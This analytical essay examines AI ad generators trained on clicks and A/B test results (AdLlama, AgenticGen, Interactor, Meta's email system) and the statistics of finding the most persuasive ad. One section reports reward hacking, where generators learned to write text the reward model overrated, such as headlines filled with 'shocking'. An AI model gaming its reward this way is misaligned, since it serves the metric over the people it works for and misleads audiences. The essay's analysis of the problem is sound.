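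A related problem is that a bandit shows different variants at different times. If it gave the hotel ad most of its impressions on a weekend, the ad's CTR would partly reflect how people click on weekends. To avoid this, *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization* judged the variants in two of its live tests by the first batch only, when all had equal traffic.

Stopping a test early is tempting because one ad is always ahead. In the lamp example, the sleeping-partner ad was ahead after 2,100 impressions, but there was still a 44% chance that one of the others was better. In the bank's campaign, only one of the ads on one website had produced conversions after the first week, and a rule based only on the raw numbers would have declared it the winner. Early results also tend to overstate how good the leading ad is.

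The most basic limit of a bandit test is that it can only choose among the variants in its pool. In the simulation based on Meta's email campaign, one version of the pool had ten human-written variants and the ten AI-written ones that a predictive model ranked highest. None of the AI variants beat the best human one, so the test could not have found a better variant, however much traffic it had or however it divided that traffic. When the pool included the model's top thirty, the test found a better one every time.

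A bandit also learns very little that applies elsewhere. It stores only two numbers about the sleeping-partner ad, α and β, which wouldn't help someone sell tents. Borrowing between levels, as Roblox does, passes on that a campaign is doing well but not why. Results from one ad can improve the next only if they reach whatever writes the ads.

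## Training the generator on clicks and purchases

Engineers train the model that writes the ads on the results of many sellers' ads. They collect pairs of ads in which one did better than the other, train a reward model to predict which ad in a pair will do better, and then adjust the generator to write ads that the reward model scores highly. AI companies train chatbots in much the same way on the judgments of paid raters, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ratings for ads come from people who see them while scrolling and don't know that their responses count as ratings.

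One forerunner is *Causal Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Panagiotis Angelopoulos, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra. According to Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, they trained a language model on A/B test results to write email subject lines, which got a higher click-through rate (CTR) than lines people had written. Lee calls the trained model a "policy improvement operator", meaning it takes an existing text and returns a better one. Using texts from the same test, the researchers trained it to prefer turning a middling text into the best one over turning it into the worst one.

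### Why the ads come in pairs

Showing the reward model each ad together with its CTR would be simpler, but CTR also depends on the ad's picture, product and audience, and on the time of year. In Loghmani's example, cheap holiday rentals get more bookings and often have "affordable" in the title, so a model trained on booking records might learn to call a luxury riverside house affordable.

Loghmani also produced this kind of mistake deliberately, using answers from a question-and-answer site for academics. Answers posted there on Mondays get higher scores, apparently because more people are reading. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained two models. The model that only imitated the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its answers, about the one in seven expected. The model that learned to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers used it in 21.2%,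 although the greeting had not caused the higher scores.

Comparing ads that differ in only one respect avoids most of this. Meta had many such ads because advertisers often enter several texts for one ad and keep the image, title and targeting the same. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* used about 7 million pairs of these texts, all written by people and with at least 2,000 impressions each. The text with the higher CTR in each pair counted as the winner. A reward model trained on these pairs was better at ranking similar texts than one trained on each text's CTR.

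These pairs are not perfectly matched either, because divergent delivery can send the two texts to different audiences. One text could win just because its audience clicks more.

### The reward model's formula

Reward models for ads usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model gives each ad a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the chance that one ad beats the other:

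P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two ads with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A lead of 0.3 gives the higher-scoring ad a 57% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave these chances the same.

During training, the reward model scores both ads in a pair. The penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the ad that actually won. The penalty is 0.56 when P is 57%, 0.69 when P is 50%, and 2.30 when P is only 10%. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty over all the pairs.

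Because the reward model takes the ad as input, it can apply what it has learned to products that weren't in its training data. If ads that open with a question tend to do better for lamps, tents and dentists, the model will give a higher score to a piano ad that opens with a question.

### Changing what the generator writes

The next step is reinforcement learning. The generator writes a text, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring texts less likely. No shopper is involved at this stage, so the generator can practice as often as the company is willing to pay for. Meta's researchers used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

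r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

Here x is the generator's input, y is the ad it writes, and r is the reward model's score. The last term discourages long texts, which the generator otherwise tended to write. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. KL is the average, over the generator's texts, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If β is 0.1 and training has made a lamp ad 20 times as likely as before, the logarithm is about 3 and the penalty is 0.3 points of reward. The change is worthwhile only if the reward model's score for the ad is high enough to make up for that penalty.

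Leaving out the length penalty, the best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

With β at 0.1, if one ad scores 0.3 higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 20. But an ad that the original model would have written once in a billion attempts would still be extremely rare. The penalty is meant to keep the text readable, but it also means that one round of training mostly makes the generator write more often the kinds of ads it could already write. If a company trained repeatedly, and measured the drift in each round from the latest model instead of the original, the generator could move much farther from the original.

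### AdLlama

Meta's researchers called the model they trained this way AdLlama. It is part of a tool that takes an advertiser's text and suggests other versions. The tool previously used a 7-billion-parameter language model, based on Llama 2 Chat, that had learned to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads. AdLlama is that model after further training on clicks, so comparing the two shows the effect of the further training.

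From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a click-through rate of roughly 3.3%, compared with roughly 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03).

The size of the gain is much less certain than its existence. The estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of CTR, with a coefficient of 0.0651 and a standard error of 0.0299. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.0065 to 0.1237, which converts to a CTR gain of between 0.7% and 13.2%. Without adjustments for things like each advertiser's past CTR, the rates were 3.44% and 3.04%, a relative difference of 13%, which is larger than the adjusted estimate.

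The test also measured the effect of offering advertisers AdLlama, which isn't quite the same as the effect of the text it wrote. Advertisers could ignore its suggestions, edit them or run up to five versions of a text at once. Many ads in the AdLlama group may have contained nothing written by AdLlama, in which case its own texts did better than the group's average. On the other hand, advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8) without creating more ads. Some of the extra clicks may have come from the delivery system having more versions of each ad to choose from.

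These results came from a reward model that picked the winner in only about 57% of the pairs it had not seen. A reward model this weak can still train the generator if it scores better texts even slightly higher on average and its mistakes are mostly random, because the mistakes largely cancel out over a long training run. Many of the pairs were also probably close to ties, where the better text could easily have lost.

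The researchers describe their method as equivalent to "a single round of offline RL", meaning reinforcement learning from a fixed set of old results. Those results were for ads that people had written, so the generator did not learn from the results of its own ads, though the researchers propose this as a next step. They trained on clicks and report no effect on purchases. An advertiser also had to select each text before anyone saw it.

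The test is nearly three years old, and the model was small even then. A current model might already write the kind of ads AdLlama had to learn, in which case training on clicks would add less. But it might also learn more from the same 7 million pairs.

### Fifty versions of an email

Lee has since worked with researchers at Meta on a system that uses the same kind of ranking model but leaves the generator's weights alone. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* describes how it works:

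1. The generator reads an email that a person wrote and produces five alternatives.
2. A small reward model, trained on the same advertiser's past A/B tests, ranks them.
3. The generator reads the ranked list, writes a critique of what the better ones have in common, and uses it to write five more.
4. The reward model ranks all ten, and the top one goes to people for review.

The system runs this process many times in parallel to build a set of candidates. Past results influence the generator only through the ranked list. Its critiques are in plain English, so a person could read them.

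In the main test, the researchers sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people, using Thompson sampling over three batches. The best AI-written version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one. In two smaller tests, the gain was 46.7% for a notification sent to 2.7 million people and 36.2% for another email sent to 2.1 million.

Luck in measurement doesn't explain the 45.1%. If the three batches were about equal, each version went to around 34,000 people in the first batch. Even with an open rate of 5%, the chance error for each version would be about 2.4% of its open rate.

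A more serious problem is that the test included 40 AI versions and only 10 human ones. If all 50 had come from equally good writers, the best would still have been an AI version 80% of the time, and the top six would all have been AI versions, as they were in the test, about 24% of the time. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the average human one, so the typical AI version was not obviously better than what people had written. The smaller tests were similarly lopsided, with 10 AI versions against 3 human ones and 25 against 7. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from making more attempts and keeping the best. This hardly matters to an advertiser, since a generator can produce 40 versions for almost nothing, but it matters a great deal for judging whether the system has become better at persuading.

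The reward model was bad at predicting which versions would do best. The version it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, and the version that won was 19th in its ranking. Three of its top ten beat the average human version, a lower proportion than among all 50. Its top thirty included five of the six versions that beat the best human one, but thirty versions picked at random would include at least five of them about 22% of the time. These results may understate the model's accuracy, because it had already selected the AI versions over several others, and it is harder to rank a group after removing the weakest members.

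It is also unclear how much the past results helped. None of the 40 AI versions came from the same generator without the reward model, so the live tests cannot separate the effect of the past results from that of a good language model. A language model can do badly without such guidance, though. In an earlier experiment, described in *Let AI Entertain You* (2023), email subject lines that ChatGPT wrote without a reward model brought 6.5% fewer sessions than lines produced by a simple rule. But ChatGPT in 2023 was much weaker than the models companies use now.

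Opening an email is an even smaller step than clicking on an ad, and without purchase figures, it's unclear whether a 45% increase in opens led to more sales.

### Overfitting to a reward model

A reward model is only reliable for ads similar to those it learned from. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to write whatever scores highest, and eventually the easiest way to score higher is to write ads that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. AdLlama's scores kept rising during training, but after a certain point its texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers had saved copies of the model along the way, and they chose one from before the decline using a separate reward model trained on different data and ratings from a few people.

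The same thing happens when the generator only revises its texts. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization* trained two reward models on separate sets of past experiments, one to guide the revisions and the other only to score the results. The table uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the models' average scores into the chance that a revised text would beat a first draft.

| Rounds of revision | According to the reward model that guided them | According to the independent reward model |
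|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 59% |
| 2 | 58% | 56% |
| 3 | 57% | 54% |

The first round improved the texts by both measures. After that, the guiding model's scores changed little while the independent model's scores worsened, so the team used one round in its live tests.

*From What Works to Why It Works* gives a more extreme example. Its researchers trained a generator on A/B tests of headlines, and the share of its headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The headlines also became more exaggerated in general, and their vocabulary narrowed. "Shocking" may well have helped some headlines in the tests, but a word that works when it is rare will not necessarily work in almost half of all headlines. The researchers propose giving the generator both the test results and tested explanations of why headlines work, such as that they arouse curiosity.

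Overfitting limits what a company can get from old data, however much computing power it has. The generator could write many more practice ads, but they would give the reward model no new data about shoppers. To go further, the company would need to show the new ads to people, measure what they do and update the reward model. The speed of this loop depends on how many people see the ads and how long they take to respond. A single round of training, as in AdLlama's case, is therefore weak evidence of what many rounds with fresh results could do.

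### Twelve videos for each product

ByteDance has completed one such round with real responses to its own generated ads. For AgenticGen, Bu and colleagues trained a planner with 8 billion parameters. The planner chooses among more than a dozen strategies, such as changing the music, rearranging existing clips or imitating the story of a successful video. It then writes detailed instructions for separate video tools, which the training leaves unchanged.

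The training data came from the reserved traffic in which TikTok shows a product's twelve videos at random. All twelve get similar numbers of impressions from similar people, so the team calls this impression-balanced delivery. Differences in CTR can then only come from the videos or from chance, which solves the problem with Meta's pairs.

Chance still has a large effect on click counts. At a CTR of 2%, a video shown the minimum 1,000 times gets about 20 clicks, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If all twelve videos for the lamp were equally good, the luckiest would typically get about 27 clicks and the unluckiest about 13, and the reward model would learn that the first was twice as good as the second.

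When the videos do differ, comparing the best with the worst helps, because the gap between them is more likely to be real than the gap between two videos picked at random. It helps more when the videos differ more. If their true CTRs had a standard deviation of 10% of the average, and each video had 1,000 impressions, the video with the higher measured CTR would be the better one in about 84% of these pairs. With a standard deviation of 5%, that would drop to about 70%. Even a perfect judge of videos could not be more accurate than this on such data.

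The team collected a million pairs over a month. Its reward model picked the winner in 60.85% of the pairs held back for testing, compared with 52.92% for a version trained on individual videos instead of pairs. The reward model reached 56.55% with the video frames alone. The rest of its accuracy came from adding sound, a summary of the story and features specific to ads, such as the opening hook and the product's selling points. Bu and colleagues noticed that videos whose cuts matched the beat of the music tended to do well, so some of what the reward model learned may have little to do with the case for buying the product.

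The team trained the planner in two stages. The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the plan behind each winning video more likely relative to the plan behind the losing one, without using the reward model. The second, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the planner produce eight versions at a time and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. When the planner writes instructions, 60% of the score comes from the reward model and 40% from a second model that checks for clickbait and poor quality.

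In a live A/B test, the team compared the trained planner with its version from before these two stages, which had only learned to imitate a larger model. CTR rose by 2.72% and conversion rate (CVR) by 2.63%. Advertiser value, the number of conversions multiplied by what advertisers bid for each, rose by 9.61%.

The rise in CVR is the most interesting of these results because the planner learned mainly from clicks. If it had simply learned to attract idle clicks, the proportion of clicks leading to a conversion should have fallen. Conversions explain only part of the increase in advertiser value, however. Multiplying the first two gains gives a 5.4% increase in conversions per impression. Bu and colleagues suggest that the remaining 4% or so comes from advertisers with higher bids, who often supply better material for the planner to work with. If so, the 9.61% partly reflects which advertisers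 benefited most and overstates how much more convincing the videos became.

Bu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for any of these gains and don't state how many impressions the test used, so it's impossible to tell whether the rise in CVR is distinguishable from zero. With a CTR of 2% and a CVR of 1%, a test would need about 1.1 million impressions in each group to detect the rise in CTR reliably, and about 116 million to detect the rise in CVR. TikTok could have provided that many, since collecting a million pairs took at least 12 billion impressions if each group of twelve videos supplied one pair and every video had at least 1,000 impressions.

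Unlike AdLlama, AgenticGen was trained on data from its own videos. This makes it a closed loop, but Bu and colleagues report only one round. Ten rounds with gains of 2.72% each would raise CTR by about 31%. This is only an illustration, because the easiest improvements probably come in the first round and nobody has published results for later ones.

### A click model updated every day

The Chinese search company Baidu comes closest to continuous learning. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes the descriptions under search ads. It drafts a description, gets comments from two other models on whether the draft is informative and agrees with the advertiser's web page, then revises it. The reward for the final version combines these two judgments with a predicted click-through rate (CTR). The model that predicts CTR is trained further every day on the latest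 clicks.

Wei and colleagues describe daily updates to the click model but give no schedule for retraining the generator on its predictions, so the generator may not change every day. The click model also learns from ordinary search records rather than matched pairs. It could therefore attribute clicks to a phrase when they were due to the kind of ad the phrase usually appears in, a mistake Loghmani warns about.

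Interactor has written descriptions for most of Baidu's search ad traffic since late May 2026. In a live test covering more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million impressions, it raised Baidu's ad revenue by 0.74%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13% to 1.40%. This result is very weak evidence about the effect of training on clicks, because the best previous model had been trained with the same rewards, including predicted click-through rate (CTR). The two models' descriptions also had almost the same predicted CTR, 12.4% and 12.3%. The main improvement was that the new descriptions were more often consistent with advertisers' web pages. Higher revenue for Baidu also doesn't necessarily mean higher sales for its advertisers.

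### Comparing the four systems

The largest gain in the table below, 45.1%, comes from comparing the best of 40 AI versions with the best of 10 human ones. Only the AdLlama and AgenticGen tests compared a generator with the same generator before it had learned from results, and they found CTR gains of 6.7% and 2.72%. Those gains are worth a lot of money on platforms of this size, but they are ordinary for advertising and don't suggest a new kind of influence. None of the four tests shows whether the gains would continue, shrink or stop if a company repeated the training many times with new results.

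| System | Signal | Rounds of learning | Human approval | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Clicks on ads that people wrote | One | Advertiser selects each text | CTR +6.7% (0.7% to 13.2%) over the same model without click training |
| Meta's email system | The advertiser's past A/B tests | Generator not trained; one round of revision for each text | People review the candidates | Open rate +45.1%, best AI version against best human version |
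| AgenticGen | Mainly clicks on its own videos | One | None described | CTR +2.72%, CVR +2.63%, advertiser value +9.61% over the same planner before DPO and GRPO; no intervals |
| Interactor | Predicted clicks, plus two models' judgments of quality | Click model updated daily; schedule for the writer not reported | Advertisers authorize AI ads in general; software filters them and staff check samples | Baidu's ad revenue +0.74% (0.13% to 1.40%) over the existing system |

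## Estimating how much the best message can gain over the average one

The benefit of mass testing depends mainly on how much the true effects of different ads vary. The number of ads matters too, but usually less than one might expect.

### The best of N ads

Suppose the true effects of lamp ads follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and spread τ. A company takes N ads at random and somehow picks the one with the largest true effect. On average, that ad's effect is

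μ + τ × z

where z depends only on N. It is about 1.5 for 10 ads, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. Going from 100 ads to a million means making 10,000 times as many, but the best ad's lead over the average only about doubles.

The lead grows so slowly because the better an ad is, the faster ads like it become rare. In a normal distribution, about one ad in 3.5 million is at least 5 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a billion is at least 6. A company would therefore need nearly 300 times as many ads to find one at least 6 standard deviations above the mean as to find one at least 5 above it.

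Other distributions have heavy tails, in which extreme results are less rare. Far out in such a tail, the chance that an ad's effect exceeds x is roughly proportional to x^−α, where α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 3, ads with twice the effect are only 8 times as rare, no matter how large the effect already is. The effect of the best of N ads grows in proportion to N^(1/α), so 10,000 times as many ads multiply the best effect by the cube root of 10,000, or about 21.

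So if ad effects are normally distributed, the best of a hundred ads should beat the average by about half as much as the best of a million would, but with a heavy-tailed distribution it would be only a small fraction as much.

### Why a test's winner looks better than it is

Nobody can pick the ad with the largest true effect, because a test shows only the true effect plus some chance error. The ad with the best result is usually both good and lucky. If the true effects and the errors are both normal, and the errors have a standard deviation of s, then the real share of the winner's measured lead is on average

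τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose 100 lamp ads sell an average of 5 lamps per 10,000 impressions, their true sales rates have a standard deviation of 10% of that average, and each ad gets 10,000 impressions. Chance alone would make each ad's sales vary with a standard deviation of about 45% of the average, so only about 5% of the winner's lead is real. The winner will appear to sell more than twice as many lamps as the average ad, when it actually sells about 5% more. With 100,000 impressions per ad, the winner would really be about 14% better. With no error at all, the company would find the best ad, which is about 25% better than average. Noise exaggerates the winner's lead and also makes the company pick a worse ad.

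In an extreme example, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that replacing a website's square buttons with rounded ones raised its click-through rate (CTR) by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites with about 2 million to 2.9 million users each. They found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none distinguishable from zero. They calculate that the original test would have needed about 516,000 users per version to detect a 2% improvement reliably. Several of them have run or reviewed A/B tests at large companies for years, and they write that a change to a website typically improves results by less than 1%.

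### Two archives of political ads

Experiments on political ads are the best public source for estimating the spread, because researchers have compared many ads with a placebo and asked everybody similar questions. For *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran experiments in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Some watched one or two current campaign ads, others watched a car insurance ad, and all of them then answered a short survey. In total, 34,000 people took part in 59 experiments on 49 ads.

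The average ad changed people's opinion of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a spread of 0.07 points across ads. It changed vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The spread across ads was 2 points, which, taken literally, would mean that the best of the 49 ads moved vote intentions by about 5 points. But only a few hundred people saw each ad in a given week, and the researchers could not rule out that all the ads were equally effective (p = 0.07).

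The largest effect on opinion measured in these experiments was 0.43 points, for an ad called "Example", according to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. With a mean effect of 0.05 and a spread of 0.07, the best of 59 ads should have a true effect of about 0.21. More than half of the lead that "Example" had over the average was therefore probably luck, even if it was the best ad. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen a few dramatic effects and might have invented theories to explain them.

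A much larger archive comes from Swayable, a company that tests ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 of its experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, covering 617 video ads and more than 500,000 people. Campaigns uploaded ads they were thinking of running. Swayable showed each person either one of these ads or a public service announcement, for instance about texting while driving, and then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had every experiment that fit their criteria, so campaigns could not leave out ads that failed. They also removed the contribution of chance from the spread in the ads' measured effects, because chance accounts for most of that spread.

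The table gives their results for vote choice, in percentage points. The last three columns are calculated from their averages and spreads using the formula for the best of N, assuming a normal distribution and perfect measurement.

| Elections | Average ad | Spread | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (mostly congressional and state) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
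| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Ads had the least effect in the presidential race, where voters presumably knew the candidates best. The spreads are fairly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.14 to 0.50 points for the presidential ads and reaches down to zero for the other 2020 ads. On average across the elections, Hewitt and colleagues estimate the spread at 0.51 times the average effect, so it is common for an ad to be about 50% more persuasive than the average one, or 50% less.

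Campaigns would do worse than the table suggests because their measurements are noisy. If a presidential campaign measured each ad's effect with a standard error of 1 point, only about 10% of the top-scoring ad's measured lead over the average ad would be real. The top scorer among 100 ads would then have a true effect of about 1.1 points instead of 1.7.

### Predicting the winner

A campaign could skip the testing if it knew in advance what makes an ad persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate the ads on features that political scientists and consultants consider important, including whether an ad was positive or negative, whether it aimed to make people angry or enthusiastic, who delivered the message, and whether it contained facts. Most features that seemed to help in one set of elections made no difference in another, or even hurt. The most consistent result was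 that "pushy" ads improved opinions of the candidate more in both groups of 2020 races. This did not hold for vote choice, and the raters often disagreed about which ads were pushy.

According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the main features together accounted for 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice in 2018, 39% in the down-ballot 2020 races, and none in the 2020 presidential race. The first two figures are large enough that a model trained on one election's tests might do fairly well at choosing ads for that election, but what it learned could be out of date by the next one. The model could also detect features that nobody asked the raters about.

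### What testing is worth to a campaign

Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign to calculate the value of testing ads. They assumed that making an ad costs $15,000, that each survey respondent costs $2.50, and that without testing, a campaign gains one vote for every $200 it spends on airing ads. A campaign with $1 million would gain about 5,000 votes without testing and 1,600 more with it. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 25,000 without testing and 15,200 more with it. The larger campaign benefits more because it can test more and show the winning ad to more people. Spending 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing ads worked best in the simulation.

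A 61% increase in votes gained is large for ads whose effects differ by a fraction of a percentage point. The increase is consistent with modest effects on each viewer, because all of it comes from a small advantage applied to millions of people.

In the simulation, making an ad costs $15,000 and testing it on 700 people costs $1,750. If AI could make ads for almost nothing, the same budget would cover nearly ten times as many. If persuasiveness is normally distributed with a spread of 0.51 times the average, going from 10 ads to 100 would raise the best ad from 1.8 to 2.3 times as persuasive as the average, before any allowance for noise. That gain would be useful to a campaign, but it is small relative to the increase in the number of ads.

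US campaigns had started using AI-made ads on a large scale by the 2026 midterms. Franz and Ridout (2026) published their count in early October, in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Later that month, Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

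The multiple of 3,000 mostly reflects a tiny starting point, since it implies that campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 in 2024. The October figures are more informative. They work out to about $620,000 per ad, which suggests that campaigns used AI to make a few ads cheaply and then showed them widely. Mass testing would involve thousands of variants with little spent on most of them, though researchers who track ads could easily miss variants that ran only briefly online. None of these figures measures whether the ads persuaded anyone.

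### Survey answers, votes and purchases

People who have just watched an ad in a survey may say they will vote for a candidate and then forget the ad by election day. Effects are much smaller in field experiments, which measure what happens in real campaigns. Kalla and Broockman examined 49 such experiments in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* and found that contact from a campaign almost never persuades a meaningful number of voters in a general election between a Democrat and a Republican. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital ads in a randomized experiment with more than 1.1 million impressions and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of actual votes. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that effects in the field are roughly a hundredth of those in surveys. At that rate, even the best of a million presidential ads would change about one vote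 in 4,000, although a campaign would show it to people many times.

This objection rules out reading the survey figures as numbers of votes, but it is weaker against using them to estimate the benefit of testing, which depends on the ratio of the spread to the average. If every ad's effect shrinks by the same factor outside the survey, the best of 100 is still 2.3 times as persuasive as the average. Hewitt and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this assumption, because doing so would require measuring the effects of many different ads in the field. Some indirect evidence supports it. They cite 2021 work by O'Keefe that found surveys good at predicting which messages would change behavior most. They also reanalyzed data on policy ads that researchers had tested twice, six months apart, and found that the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again.

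The assumption could still fail if people remember some ads longer than others. An ad that does best in the first five minutes might be the one people forget soonest, and a campaign that tested ads only in surveys would keep choosing ads like that.

A closed-loop ad system avoids part of this problem because it records what people buy with their own money, outside a survey. But it is unclear whether the spread in effects among political messages also holds for product ads. A shopper has far less reason to resist a lamp ad than a partisan has to resist the other party's ad, so good and bad lamp ads might differ more. Platforms could estimate the spread for purchases from their own A/B tests, as long as they corrected for differences between ads that are due to chance.

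### Heavy tails at Bing

The strongest evidence for heavy tails in A/B tests comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analyzed about 1,500 tests of changes to Bing, with an average of about 20 million users each. Their main measure was the proportion of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Most changes barely affected it. The measured effects had a standard deviation of only 0.063%, but the best change improved the success rate by 1.5%. An improvement 24 times the standard deviation would never occur in practice if the effects were normally distributed.

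This affects how much to trust a winner. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, a later overview by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), compares a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one whose index is 1.31, close to their best estimate for Bing. The table shows what their figures imply about the true improvement behind two test results.

| Measured improvement | Expected true improvement, normal | Expected true improvement, heavy tail |
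|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 0.081% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

If the true effects of ads follow a normal distribution, a company should reduce every measured gain by the same percentage. If the distribution has a heavy tail, the company should greatly reduce good results, which are mostly luck, but barely reduce exceptional ones. A very successful ad would then be more likely to be a real discovery.

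The tail index also affects how to run the tests. Azevedo and colleagues show that with an index below 3, a company should try all its ideas in small tests, because the rare big successes are large enough to show up even in small tests. With an index above 3 and limited traffic, it should run large tests of a few ideas. But *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) finds that many small tests can also be the best strategy under a normal distribution, if each test costs little. So testing thousands of variants is not evidence that an advertiser expects to find an extraordinary one.

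The Bing results can't be applied directly to ads. Azevedo and colleagues studied changes to search ranking and the user interface, and they warn against applying their results even to newer software products. Some of their estimates of the tail also combine improvements with harmful changes. Software can break in ways that an ad can't, because a bad ad only fails to sell the product.

The fitted distribution also can't be correct at the extremes. It implies that one change in a hundred improves Bing's success rate by about 0.045% or more, which is plausible, but also that one in a million improves it by about 50% or more, which is impossible if more than two-thirds of searches already succeed. A heavy-tailed distribution can fit 1,500 tests well even if the real tail ends before improvements that rare.

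### Which distribution fits ads

The effects of ads may also follow a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail than a normal distribution but a lighter one than a power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the effect is normally distributed. This would make sense if an ad's strengths multiply each other, for example if a good picture doubles the effect of a good headline. The next table shows how many times as persuasive as the average ad the best of N ads would be under each distribution. It uses the spread from the Swayable archive, which is 0.51 times the average.

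| Number of ads | Normal | Lognormal | Heavy tail, index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 42 |

The three distributions are almost indistinguishable at 10 ads and still similar at 100, but they differ enormously at a million. The worry is about numbers that large. The archive has only 617 ads, so the public evidence is limited to the range where the choice of distribution hardly matters.

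More data on engagement doesn't necessarily settle whether the distribution is a power law or a lognormal. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) examines how people on one platform respond to individual stories, and the data don't clearly favor either. The number of views per story has a heavy tail, but views depend on how widely the platform distributes a story. A video that reaches 50 million people may be no more persuasive to each viewer than one that reaches 5,000.

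*Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* concludes from the best 10% of the ads Swayable tested in 2025 that the most effective messages can persuade people whatever the topic. That may be true, but when ads are ranked by their measured results, the top 10% will include many that scored well partly by chance.

The heavy-tailed column is hard to believe for political persuasion, because an ad 42 times as persuasive as the average presidential ad would change the stated vote of about 36 in every 100 viewers. It is also hard to believe for clicks, because it would raise a CTR of 2% to 84%. But purchases are so rare that the same multiple is at least arithmetically possible. The lamp ads sell 5 lamps per 10,000 impressions, and 42 times as many would be 210, or about 2% of impressions. If ads have a heavy tail anywhere, it is more likely to be in sales of cheap products than in votes.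 Even then, it would probably come from something like a very attractive offer that the average ad doesn't mention.

My best reading of this evidence would be a spread of about half the average and a tail somewhere between normal and lognormal.

With those figures, searching through a million ads would find one about 3 to 9 times as persuasive as the average. That ad would be very valuable to an advertiser, but it still wouldn't persuade most viewers, because the average ad has so little effect.

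### Moving the whole distribution

These calculations all assume that the ads come from a fixed distribution, as they would if a company kept using an unchanged model. A generator that learns can shift that distribution by improving the average ad, so the best of the next hundred starts from a higher base. Over repeated rounds, it can produce ads better than any in the first batch.

The best AI-written version from Meta's email system beat the best human-written one by 45.1%. In an offline check of the system, reported in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, one round of revision moved the median text to the 91st percentile of the first drafts, according to a reward model that had not guided the revision. In a normal distribution, that is 1.34 standard deviations above the mean. If the spread stayed the same, the best of 100 revised texts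 would be about as good as the best of 10,000 first drafts.

But that percentile is only a reward model's prediction, and the live test showed no obvious shift relative to human writers.

The live comparisons of trained and untrained generators are better evidence, and they showed smaller shifts. AgenticGen's training raised CTR by 2.72%. If the standard deviation of its videos' true CTRs is 10% of the average, which is only a guess, that gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A company would need about nine such rounds of training to match the gain from testing a million variants instead of 100. Nine rounds may well cost less than testing a million videos, and the best-of-N formula doesn't limit how many rounds a company can run.

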